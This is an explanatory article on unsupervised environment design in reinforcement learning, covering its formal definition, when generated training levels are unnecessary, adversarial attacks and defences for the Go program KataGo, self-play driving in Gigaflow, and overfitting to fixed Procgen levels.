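# Generating Training Environments for Reinforcement Learning When the Test Environment Cannot Be Modelled

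## What unsupervised environment design is and when it is claimed to be needed

In unsupervised environment design (UED), a program produces the environments where a reinforcement-learning agent trains. A human designer describes an environment but leaves some of its features open, and the program repeatedly fills them in while the agent learns. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the formal framework. Recent work such as *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from its definitions.

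### Reinforcement learning in a small maze

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent (a program that chooses actions) receives an observation of its surroundings, acts, and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode. Most formulations discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps into the episode by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1.

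For example, one maze in Dennis and colleagues' experiments is a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall round the edge, which leaves 169 tiles free. The agent in training, or student, sees only a 5-by-5 patch and knows which way it is facing. If it reaches the goal at step k of an episode that lasts at most N steps, it receives 1 − 0.9 × k/N, so the reward is higher for faster solutions. With N = 250, the reward is 0.82 for reaching the goal at step 50, 0.1 for reaching it at the last step, and zero if the student never reaches it. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, which reduces the 0.82 to a return of about 0.64.

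The positions of the walls, the goal and the starting tile define a level. The experiments allowed up to 50 inner walls, so there are more than 10^47 possible levels, too many to train on all of them. *PACE* (2026) points out that when the level space is large, the student sees only a small subset of it, so the choice of subset matters.

The mazes exist only in a simulator, a program that computes how an environment responds to the agent's actions. Simulators are popular because they supply as much experience as training needs, while real-world experience is scarce. Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain in *PAIRED*, a plain-language account of the 2020 work, that an agent learns what is built into the simulator and tends to do badly on tasks that differ even slightly. They add that a simulator that covers the complexity of the real world is extremely hard to build. It therefore helps to distinguish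 the training environments, which the designer controls, from the test environment, which is the set of situations the trained agent will meet in use, whether or not anyone can describe them beforehand. Dennis and colleagues open with the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects may be stacked on one another, and the designer may not know beforehand how they typically lie.

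Domain randomisation is the simplest way to choose training levels by program. It draws them at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the student can do. In the maze, it scatters walls uniformly over the grid. Jaques and Dennis show a student trained this way failing in a simple maze called Four Rooms because it never learned to walk around walls. Random scattering can produce the Four Rooms layout but almost never does. If 50 walls are placed at random on the 167 tiles not occupied by the start or the goal, the chance that they fill a particular run of ten tiles is about three in a million.

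Four Rooms tested zero-shot transfer, which is how well the student performs, without further training, on levels it never trained on. The term covers both levels outside the training range, such as one with more walls than any training level had, and levels inside the range but improbable, such as Four Rooms.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised reinforcement learning"

The word "unsupervised" causes confusion here, because many researchers use "unsupervised reinforcement learning" to mean training without a reward. The standard example is DIAYN, the method presented in *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018). Before each episode the program draws a skill number z at random, and the policy receives z as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from the state s which skill is running. The policy then receives the pseudo-reward log q(z|s) − log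 p(z), where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With six equally likely skills, the pseudo-reward is log 6, about 1.79, when the state identifies the skill with certainty, and zero when the state carries no information about it. So the policy does best when each skill leads to recognisably different states. A simulated two-legged runner trained this way learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips, though no reward was specified for any of these. A later stage of training uses a real task reward and starts from the skill that already scores best on it.

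DIAYN's environment stays the same throughout training, and learning many behaviours without a reward evidently does not make those behaviours robust to changed surroundings. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which uses "unsupervised" in the same reward-free sense, tested an earlier skill-learning method whose agent always began at the same point. When the agent started elsewhere at evaluation, the same skill number produced different movements. The paper attributes this to the policy's reliance on absolute position, and instead gives the policy an encoding of the state that leaves such information out.

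UED normally keeps the reward, but no person specifies each environment. It overlaps with research on learning without a given reward. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues had a program propose the tasks on which an agent learns to learn quickly, but they assumed that the dynamics (how the world responds to actions) remain the same across tasks. Without that assumption, there is little reason to expect practice on invented tasks to help with real ones. Dennis and colleagues say that this method, unlike theirs, does not modify the environment or adapt the tasks to the agent's progress. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has more in common with UED, since a program selects environments for an agent that explores with no reward at all. The exploration trains a world model, a learned predictor of how environments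 behave, which the agent later uses for whatever tasks people set. The paper claims to be the first to combine environment selection with reward-free exploration.

### The formal definition

The framework starts from the standard partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes one fully specified environment as a tuple ⟨A, O, S, T, I, R, γ⟩. An underspecified POMDP adds one element, Θ. In the table, Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over S.

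| Symbol | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | the actions open to the agent | turning, stepping forward |
| S | the states, each a complete description of the situation | where the student, the goal and every wall are, and how many steps have passed |
| O | the possible observations | the 5-by-5 patch and the direction faced |
| T: S × A → Δ(S) | the transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state | a step forward moves the student one tile, unless a wall is there |
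| I: S → O | the observation function | cuts the visible patch out of the full map |
| R: S → ℝ | the reward function | 1 − 0.9 × k/N at the goal, otherwise 0 |
| γ | the discount factor | 0.995 |
| Θ | the possible settings of the free parameters | positions of the start, the goal and the walls |

The free parameters affect the transition function, which becomes T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S). Choosing one setting θ from Θ turns the underspecified environment into an ordinary POMDP, called a level. Dennis and colleagues let θ change at every time step, so strictly a level corresponds to a sequence of settings, one for each of the H steps of an episode. They need this for another experiment, in which the free parameters are extra forces applied to a simulated hopping robot's joints at each step. In the maze, one setting holds for the whole episode.

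The student does not receive θ. It has to learn where the walls are by walking around, so Dennis and colleagues gave its network a memory. Samvelyan (2024) notes in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that adding θ to the observations turns the problem into a contextual decision process.

The generator is then a function Λ: Π → Δ(Θ^H), where Π is the set of all possible policies. It maps the student's current policy to a probability distribution over parameter settings, from which the next training levels are drawn. The student begins with a random policy, the generator supplies levels to suit it, the student trains on them, and the cycle repeats until the policy stops changing or the computing budget runs out. In the 2020 definition, UED is the problem of choosing Λ so that the levels support the continued learning of the student's current policy.

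Domain randomisation is the special case of the definition where Λ returns the same distribution for every policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as a generator maximising a score that is the same for all levels, which amounts to drawing levels at random. The generator can instead be rewarded for a low return by the student, or for high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the student's own.

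Later papers differ on how much of the environment θ may alter. In *TRACED* (2025), θ sets the initial state and the transitions, while all levels share one reward function. In *COvolve* (2026), it may also change the observations and the reward, and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends generation to pairs of a task and a level. One reward function is enough for the maze because whether the student stands on the goal is a fact about the state, wherever the goal is. When θ can alter R, the generator helps determine what counts as success, so the designer also has to check the reward.

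### Misspecified environments and misspecified rewards

Dennis and colleagues also give a safety reason. They argue that many of the risks of AI systems come from a system acting unexpectedly in a situation its designer had not considered, and that a generator might produce such situations during training, "hopefully detecting troublesome cases before they appear in deployment settings". Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, connected this to a more familiar argument for AI risk when he summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. In that argument, people have to specify parts of the training procedure, and bad outcomes may follow if they specify them poorly. The usual example is the reward function. Shah argues that the same concern applies to the environment, since a system trained in simulation may fail if the simulation is not similar enough to the real environment.

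The maze shows how an error in the reward differs from an error in the training environments. Suppose the designer rewards the student for every new tile it visits but not for reaching the goal. Anybody who watches a few training episodes will see the student wander past the goal. Now suppose the reward is right, but the training mazes have so few walls that the student can nearly always walk straight to the goal. Every training episode looks fine, and the fault shows up only when the student meets a long wall. Checking the reward function, however carefully, would not have revealed it earlier. Randomising the mazes does not avoid the error, because a uniform distribution is itself a specification. Shah observes that random mazes often do not have enough walls.

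With UED, the designer no longer has to specify the distribution over levels, but still has to specify the reward function and Θ. A generator can find combinations of features that nobody thought of, but only from the features the designer included in Θ. If Θ contains only the positions of walls, for example, no generator will produce a slippery floor, even if the floors are slippery in use. The safety case for UED is therefore narrower than the phrase "a situation the designer had not considered" suggests.

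### The claim of 2020

In the conclusion of their paper, Dennis and colleagues write that UED "may be unnecessary" in environments like games, if the designer's model of the test environment is accurate or if the designer can "easily enumerate all of the important cases". They write that it "could provide an approach to building AI systems" for many ambitious uses in real-world settings that are "difficult to accurately model".

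A designer can do without UED if they either have an accurate model of the test environment or can list the cases it will contain. Someone training an agent for a card game has an accurate model, the rules and the shuffle, and can sample as many realistic deals from it as training requires, although nobody could write out all the deals. Someone training a gripper for a packing line with twelve kinds of box can list the cases and train on them, even without knowing how often each kind will appear.

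The word "easily" matters as well. In their introduction, Dennis and colleagues give two reasons to automate: correctly listing the edge cases of a real application could be impractical or impossible, and even a developer who knew every edge case might need a great deal of time to specify the distribution. A designer who knows all the cases but would need months to build them therefore still has a reason to generate levels.

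The phrase "may be unnecessary" leaves open the possibility that generated levels help even in a game, for instance because a well-ordered sequence of levels speeds up learning. "Could provide an approach" is a hope about real-world settings, which the 2020 experiments do not test. Those experiments used simulated mazes and a simulated robot, and Jaques and Dennis admit that simple gridworlds do not reflect the complexity of real tasks. The paper also does not claim that UED is necessary wherever modelling is hard, or that it will succeed there.

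The 2020 claim also leaves a wide middle ground, since it doesn't specify how accurate a model has to be before a designer can stop worrying about the levels. A warehouse simulator may have the shapes of the objects right but their friction wrong, and a list of important cases may be complete for ordinary days but useless in the week before Christmas.

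## When the designer knows the test environment and generation is unnecessary

Few designers could immediately say whether they meet either condition of the 2020 claim by having an accurate model of the test environment or an easy list of the important cases. They can more easily say whether they know the rules exactly, whether they can list and test the cases that matter, whether they have a representative sample of real cases, and whether the environment includes other agents.

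### Four questions about the test environment

A designer knows the rules exactly if a program can compute what follows from any action in any state, with the right probabilities when chance is involved. This is true of chess, Go and card games, but not of a gripper in a warehouse, because nobody can write down exactly how a crumpled bag will slide.

A designer may instead know the test environment as a list of cases. Suppose a pump controller reads ten yes/no sensors and reacts only to their current values. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so at a minute per test an engineer can check the finished controller on all of them in about 17 hours. The engineer needs no theory of the pump, since the tests can run on the pump itself. Such lists grow quickly, though. If the controller's response also depends on the previous reading, there are 1,024² pairs of readings, just over a million, and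 testing them all would take about two years.

A designer can know the exact rules of a test environment without being able to list every case. The rules of Go fit on a page, but each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives about 10^172 arrangements. A designer can also have a complete list but no model, as the pump engineer does. An exact model allows unlimited practice, but no amount of practice in Go can assure the designer about every case, as testing a complete list from end to end does.

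A designer with neither may still have a representative sample, such as a year of recorded orders at a warehouse. Training on the recordings exposes the agent to events at roughly the right frequencies, without anyone having to specify them. But a sample provides little information about events too rare to be likely to appear in it. If the finished agent handles n independently drawn cases without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 cases, that limit is about one in a thousand, so the agent could still have a failure rate of one in a hundred thousand. The sample also has to come from the conditions where the agent will work.

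The other agents in a recording also can't react to what the student does. In nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic, pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested a driving policy on nuPlan in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They traced four of its 15 collisions to pedestrians who walked into the car while it was standing still or swerving, when real pedestrians would probably have stopped.

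If the environment contains other agents, a designer who knows the rules perfectly still knows only part of the transition function. In a two-player game, for example, the next position the student faces depends on the opponent's reply as well as the rules.

### Why a fixed game needs no generated levels

Chess always starts from the same position under the same rules. In UED terms, the set Θ of possible settings has one member, so a generator has nothing to choose. The simulator is the test environment, because the same program computes the legal moves in training and in a match.

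Only the opponent varies, and in self-play the student plays against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. At the start, both sides move at random, and the student wins about half its games. Later, the opponent has improved as much as the student and punishes mistakes it would once have missed. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on driving simulation, describes self-play as an automatic curriculum for this reason.

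AlphaZero is the standard example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of each game and no human games to study. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. Before each move, a tree search plays out possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. The search returns a better set of move probabilities, π, and both sides choose their moves from it. At the end of the game the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights w to reduce

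(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖w‖²

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network plays the next games.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 to train the networks. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the champion shogi (Japanese chess) program, in less than two. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained program beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72, and beat Elmo 90 times and lost eight. It also found the twelve most common human chess openings without anyone listing them as cases to practise, and beat Stockfish from each of them.

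This success extends only to the game a network was trained on. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. If a designer wanted one agent to play board games in general, including games not yet invented, Θ would have many members and the choice of training levels would matter again.

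Generating levels for a game with known rules takes extra computation. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a generator and a second agent alongside the student, and both agents have to play every level. In games of chance, generation can also teach the student the wrong odds. Suppose an opponent holds a hidden ace in 10% of deals, and a bet wins one point if the ace is absent and loses three if it is present. The bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. A generator that searches for deals where the student loses might deal the ace half the time. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point, so the student learns never to bet and gives up an average of 0.6 points per deal in real play. A designer who can shuffle a real deck can avoid this by training the student on those deals instead.

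### The attacks on KataGo

The 2020 claim should be most likely to hold in games, and Go is a hard test of it. KataGo is an open-source Go program trained by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero. Its strongest network in 2022 had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor, and played far better than any human. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether KataGo had come close to such a strategy.

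Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the weights. It learned only from its own moves because its purpose was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. A randomly initialised adversary would lose every game and learn slowly, so they started it against an early version of KataGo with little search and moved to stronger versions as its win rate rose.

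The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how much it searches), and 72% against an unpatched KataGo with ten million visits. The whole attack used less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

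Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. KataGo's designers had modelled the rules perfectly but had not modelled the opponents. Self-play had made KataGo very strong against opponents who play well, but had evidently not taught it to handle this kind of bad play.

### Attempts to defend it

KataGo's developer began adding countermeasures in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested these countermeasures and two defences of their own by training new adversaries against each defended program.

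The developer defended KataGo by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions that showed the cyclic attack. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. But against the December 2023 network, one new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a new cyclic adversary won 65% at 4,096 visits. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training, but another cyclic adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

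Tseng and colleagues' first defence made KataGo harder to attack, particularly when it had plenty of search, but did not stop the attacks. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, with 18% of its games against that opponent and the rest in self-play, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against. However, the last adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which took less than 5% of the computing used for the defended KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

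The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the convolutional design might explain why KataGo misjudged large rings of stones. However, a cyclic adversary still beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. With the network design largely ruled out, they regard self-play as a likely cause, because an agent that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may never have to correct its misjudgement of these rings.

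None of this shows that generated levels would have protected KataGo from attack. The hand-written positions were in effect a small set of extra levels, and the arms race supplied new opponents automatically. Both methods are similar to UED, and neither was enough at the scale that Tseng and colleagues tried. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. The obstacle was the computing needed to find those attacks, since the attacking half of the arms race used 18 times as much as the defending half. They also suggest training against a population of different strategies. MAESTRO, a method Samvelyan describes, applies a similar idea to UED by choosing the level and the opponent together.

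The KataGo results therefore narrow the 2020 claim without reversing it. A designer with an exact simulator doesn't need to generate boards, but still needs to consider who will be playing.

### When it is enough that ordinary opponents rarely find such play

A defender of the original claim can reply, with some justification, that hardly anybody plays like these adversaries. Wang and colleagues expect that self-play will already have found most of the easily discovered exploits. Their own attack needed a copy of KataGo to practise against and a lot of computation.

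The strength of this reply depends on how many opponents use the cyclic attack. Suppose a Go program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 4.3% against those who use the attack, the latter being the patched KataGo's win rate at 4,096 visits. The program still wins 98.9% of its games overall if one opponent in a thousand uses the attack, but only 4.3% if all of them do.

However, the share of attackers can change after release, because an attack that takes a research team and a cluster of processors to discover may take someone else only an afternoon to learn. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can carry out the cyclic attack without help from a computer, and that it also works on other strong Go programs that the adversary never trained against. Once people knew of the weakness, online players found more positions that triggered it.

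So the reply suffices for a program that teaches hobby players, where losing a game does no harm and the developer can patch each exploit as it appears. It would not suffice where opponents gain by winning and can practise on a copy of the agent, as in an online tournament with prize money, or where even one loss would do too much harm. In those settings, the designer should train attackers before release and test the agent against a newly trained attacker, because a defended KataGo looked safe against every attack it had already seen.

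### Driving by self-play in a randomised simulator

Driving lies between the two situations in the 2020 claim. Engineers have good approximate models of how a car moves and detailed maps of many cities, but they can't list every traffic situation, and other drivers react to the car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy entirely by self-play, with no recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 road users in each world and controls them all with one network. The team varied the following features at random.

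| Feature | What varied |
|---|---|
| Maps | eight synthetic maps, rescaled, sheared and flipped into 128 variants |
| Traffic | 1 to 150 road users in random starting places |
| Routes | a random destination and up to three waypoints |
| Vehicles | length from 0.8 to 7 metres, width from 0.8 to 3 metres, top speed, acceleration, response to throttle and steering |
| Reward weights | how much each agent minds collisions, leaving the road, discomfort, running red lights and so on |
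| Traffic lights | length of each phase, with some lights missing and all lights off in 20% of episodes |
| Erratic drivers | up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason |

The reward weights matter most for varying the opponents. An agent with a low penalty for running red lights will run them if that gets it to its goal sooner. Each agent receives its own weights as an input but can't see anyone else's, so it has to cope with cautious and reckless drivers without knowing which is which. One network therefore supplies a varied population of opponents, which KataGo's self-play did not have.

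Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, which comes to less than $8,000 for the full run. They then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks built by other groups.

On CARLA, which uses hand-designed traffic scenarios, it averaged 94.7 out of 100 over three sets of routes, against 88.3 for the best earlier programs. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 against 92.2. On Waymax, which replays recorded traffic from several US cities with simulated drivers following the recorded paths, it scored 99.16 against at most 94.3. nuPlan gives the cleanest comparison because it has real maps and an established score, and the gain there is small. The training maps were altered versions of CARLA's own, so CARLA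 tests transfer to new scenarios more than to new roads. Waymax has no overall score, and the team devised the one they report, but the new program also did better on the separate measures, with collisions in 0.43% of scenarios against 4.59% for a policy trained to imitate human drivers.

The paper's most striking figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from simulated traffic in which every other driver was a copy of the same policy, set to drive carefully. Given the KataGo results, a policy's success with copies of itself should be treated as weak evidence of how it will perform with unfamiliar agents.

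Gigaflow did all this without regret-based generation, choosing maps, vehicles and routes by domain randomisation instead. Training still adapted to the policy's progress in two ways. The surrounding traffic improved along with the policy, and a filter discarded steps from which the policy would learn little. These were steps with an advantage close to zero, as in most driving in a straight line. The advantage is an estimate of how much better or worse an action turned out than a second network had predicted. The filter removed about 80% of all steps and more than doubled the speed of training. In shorter comparison runs, a policy trained without it levelled off at a substantially lower score on one of the CARLA route sets.

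This filter has much the same purpose as a generator that looks for levels the student can learn from, but it works after the simulator has produced the experience. That is practical when a million kilometres costs $5, but would be wasteful in a simulator that needs minutes for each episode. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues showed that a designer can do very well without a regret-based generator, but they did not run one for comparison, so it is unknown whether one would have helped.

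Later work suggests that variety among the other drivers was essential. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps with fixed reward weights, then tested them among copies of themselves and among cars following a simple rule-based model. More training did not close the performance gap between the two kinds of traffic. The paper credits Gigaflow's randomised reward weights with solving this problem. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among mixed traffic, although the self-play versions had twice as many training updates. Copies of the student may therefore not be the only way to get useful traffic.

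Randomising rewards does not guarantee good results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on Gigaflow's ideas and trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team hopes to deploy them. The policies performed worse than Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. Their failures included ignoring stop signs and relying too much on other cars to cooperate, as one would expect of policies trained only through self-play.

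Moving from simulated to human traffic also remains difficult. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads. On a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, Gigaflow's policy scored 0.62, the best model trained on recordings scored 0.66, and the recorded drivers themselves scored 0.72. Gigaflow's policy also received the positions of nearby cars directly, instead of having to extract them from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since reported that driving learned by self-play carries over to real-world observations after the vision system is lightly adapted.

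Sometimes a designer knows one part of the environment completely. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) deals with a developer who has the map of the target city but no recordings of how people drive there. Its method runs self-play on that map. Generated roads would add little because the real ones are available, and the remaining uncertainty is about the drivers.

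Rare events are still a reason to use generation in driving. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026), which otherwise favours large-scale self-play, cites earlier work in which a teacher program proposes traffic scenarios that are hard but solvable, and credits that work with better performance in unusual situations. Such a gain would barely change benchmark averages like Gigaflow's. A designer who is mainly worried about rare events may therefore want a generator even though randomised self-play already scores well.

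### What to train on

The table shows what follows from each situation, assuming the designer has a working simulator or can train on the real system. If the simulator is imperfect, the designer could also consider a hand-made curriculum before a generated one, since hand-made terrain sequences have worked as well as generated ones for walking robots.

| Situation | What to train on | What generation would cost for no gain |
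|---|---|---|
| The designer can list every case and test each one, as with the pump controller | Every case on the list, followed by a test of every case | Building a generator that can only return cases already on the list |
| The rules are exact, including the odds, and there is no opponent, as in a solitaire card game | Deals from a fair shuffle | Extra networks to train, and a student that may learn the wrong odds |
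| The rules are exact and opponents have little reason to hunt for exploits, as in a Go program for hobby players | Self-play from the normal starting position | Computing time spent on positions that ordinary games seldom reach |
| The rules are exact and opponents can study the agent, as in a tournament with prize money | Self-play plus attackers trained against the agent, with a fresh attacker for the final test | New boards or rule variants that do nothing about the unfamiliar opponents |
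| The designer has a large, current sample of real cases, and nothing in them reacts to the agent | The recorded cases at their recorded frequencies | A shift away from the true frequencies, which the sample already supplies |
| The designer can name what varies, simulation is very cheap, and other agents react, as in Gigaflow | Self-play with randomised surroundings and varied reward weights | A second agent and a generator to train, for a benefit nobody has measured at this scale; rare events are the likeliest exception |
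| The rules are uncertain, the cases are too many to list, and no good sample exists | Generated levels are worth trying | The cost may be justified here |

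## When the designer does not know it and must say what may vary

If a designer can neither list the cases nor sample them, building some training levels by hand may not prepare the student for what it meets later. A student that trains repeatedly on the same levels learns those particular levels, so a good training score is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones.

### How students memorise a fixed set of levels

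Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. A program builds each level from a seed number, so the supply is practically endless. They trained some students on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels. They did the same with random mazes, using larger sets. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

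| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

When trained on 100 levels, the CoinRun student solves nearly all of them but fails on a third of new levels built by the same program. Closing this gap takes several thousand training levels in CoinRun and more than 64,000 in the mazes. The number needed also depends on the network. A smaller network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels solved 87.6% of new levels, short of the 90.0% it reached with an unlimited supply.

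Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 such games, and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. At ten minutes a level, one person would need about ten months of full-time work to build that many. They also tried something close to a short hand-made course, giving the student levels in a fixed order and moving it on only when it had solved the current one. It became competent on the first several levels of most games. They then gave it levels in random order and found that it had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

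Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, looked inside the networks. They trained students on 200 levels of each Procgen game and then asked a simple classifier to name the current level from the network's internal activity. It was right 49% of the time, when guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. A student that recognises the level can follow a route that works only there. Garcin and colleagues start from a known bound on the gap between the average return on training levels and on new ones:

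gap ≤ √(2D² × I / |L|)

Here |L| is the number of training levels, D limits the size of the returns, and I is the mutual information between the policy and the training levels, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If I stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. But reducing I for its own sake is a mistake. When Garcin and colleagues favoured the levels that the network was worst at recognising, the gap shrank most, but scores on new levels were the worst of any method they tried because the student also learned less in training.

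A newer study, run on a small computing budget, supports the same conclusion. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained students on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with a policy that presses buttons at random. In five of the games, the students clearly beat random play on new levels. In Heist, they scored 2.88 on new levels after 8 million steps, while random play scored 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, about twice that of random play, but did not improve the score on new levels. The results also depend on how the trained policy picks its actions. On new levels of Miner, sampling actions from the policy's probabilities scored five times as high as random play, but always taking the most probable action scored lower than random play.

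The number of training environments also matters for language-model agents, even though they start with a great deal of knowledge from earlier training. Here the number counts whole environments, such as a simulated shop with its tools. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number from zero to nearly 2,000, and the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports that gains from more environments level off quickly when the environments are too alike. Training on ten thousand bins with the same boxes in slightly different places would probably help less than expected for the same reason.

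### The warehouse bin

Suppose the bin in Dennis and colleagues' warehouse example holds 20 different objects, each in one of 100 positions and one of four orientations. Each object has 400 possible placements, so there are 400^20 arrangements, or about 10^52. A simulator that tried a billion every second would need more than 10^35 years to try them all. The count of arrangements includes impossible ones, with two objects in the same place, but it leaves out tilting, stacking, weight and friction.

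A few lines describe the whole set of arrangements of objects in a bin: which objects there are, how large the bin is, how finely to divide it and which way the objects may face. The description doesn't include how often each arrangement occurs, which the designer doesn't know, but a program can still use it to produce any of them.

### How to specify the level space

The designer should let a feature vary if it differs from one use to the next and affects what the student should do or what it sees. In the bin, these features include the number of objects, their shapes, positions and weights, the friction of their surfaces and the lighting. The colour of the packaging makes no difference to a good grasp, but it appears in the camera image. If each training level has its own colours, the student can recognise the level by them, so the colours should vary independently of everything else.

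Some simulators have a small language for specifying what may vary. Samvelyan describes MiniHack, a toolkit for making game levels, in which a few lines can specify two rivers that may be lava, water or ice, two random monsters in random places, trees on 5% of the floor and a randomly placed staircase. The rest of the level stays as the designer wrote it.

Designers should fix whatever they are certain of, such as the gripper's shape and the camera's position. They should also keep the actions and the observation format the same on every level, as in Procgen, where every game has 15 actions and the same image size. Regularities between features are easier to overlook. If the barcode is always on the largest face of a box, the robot can infer from the barcode's position how the box lies. A generator that puts barcodes on any face will train the student to ignore this clue.

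Ranges should come from measurements where possible, with a margin for what nobody measured. A range that is too narrow leaves out real cases, but a very wide one can include impossible tasks. In their hopping-robot experiment, Dennis and colleagues limited the generator's extra forces to a fraction of the robot's own strength, raising that fraction from 0.1 to 1 over the first 300 rounds of training. When they lifted the limit, a generator rewarded only for the robot's failure made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero. PAIRED's generator, whose reward favors feasible tasks, did not do this.

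A level within the ranges may still be invalid. Two boxes may overlap, or the only box within reach may be too heavy to lift. In the bin, the simulator can drop the objects and let them settle, which removes the overlaps, and a scripted grasp can show that at least one object is within reach. Cobbe and colleagues believe that over 99% of Procgen's levels are solvable, so a few bad ones seem tolerable. Garcin and colleagues keep a generated level only if the student has solved it at least once. This takes little computation, but it also throws out levels that are too hard for now, so the designer should let the generator propose them again later. Recording broken levels separately from failed attempts also helps. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, do this for language-model agents by including "environment error" among the possible verdicts on a task.

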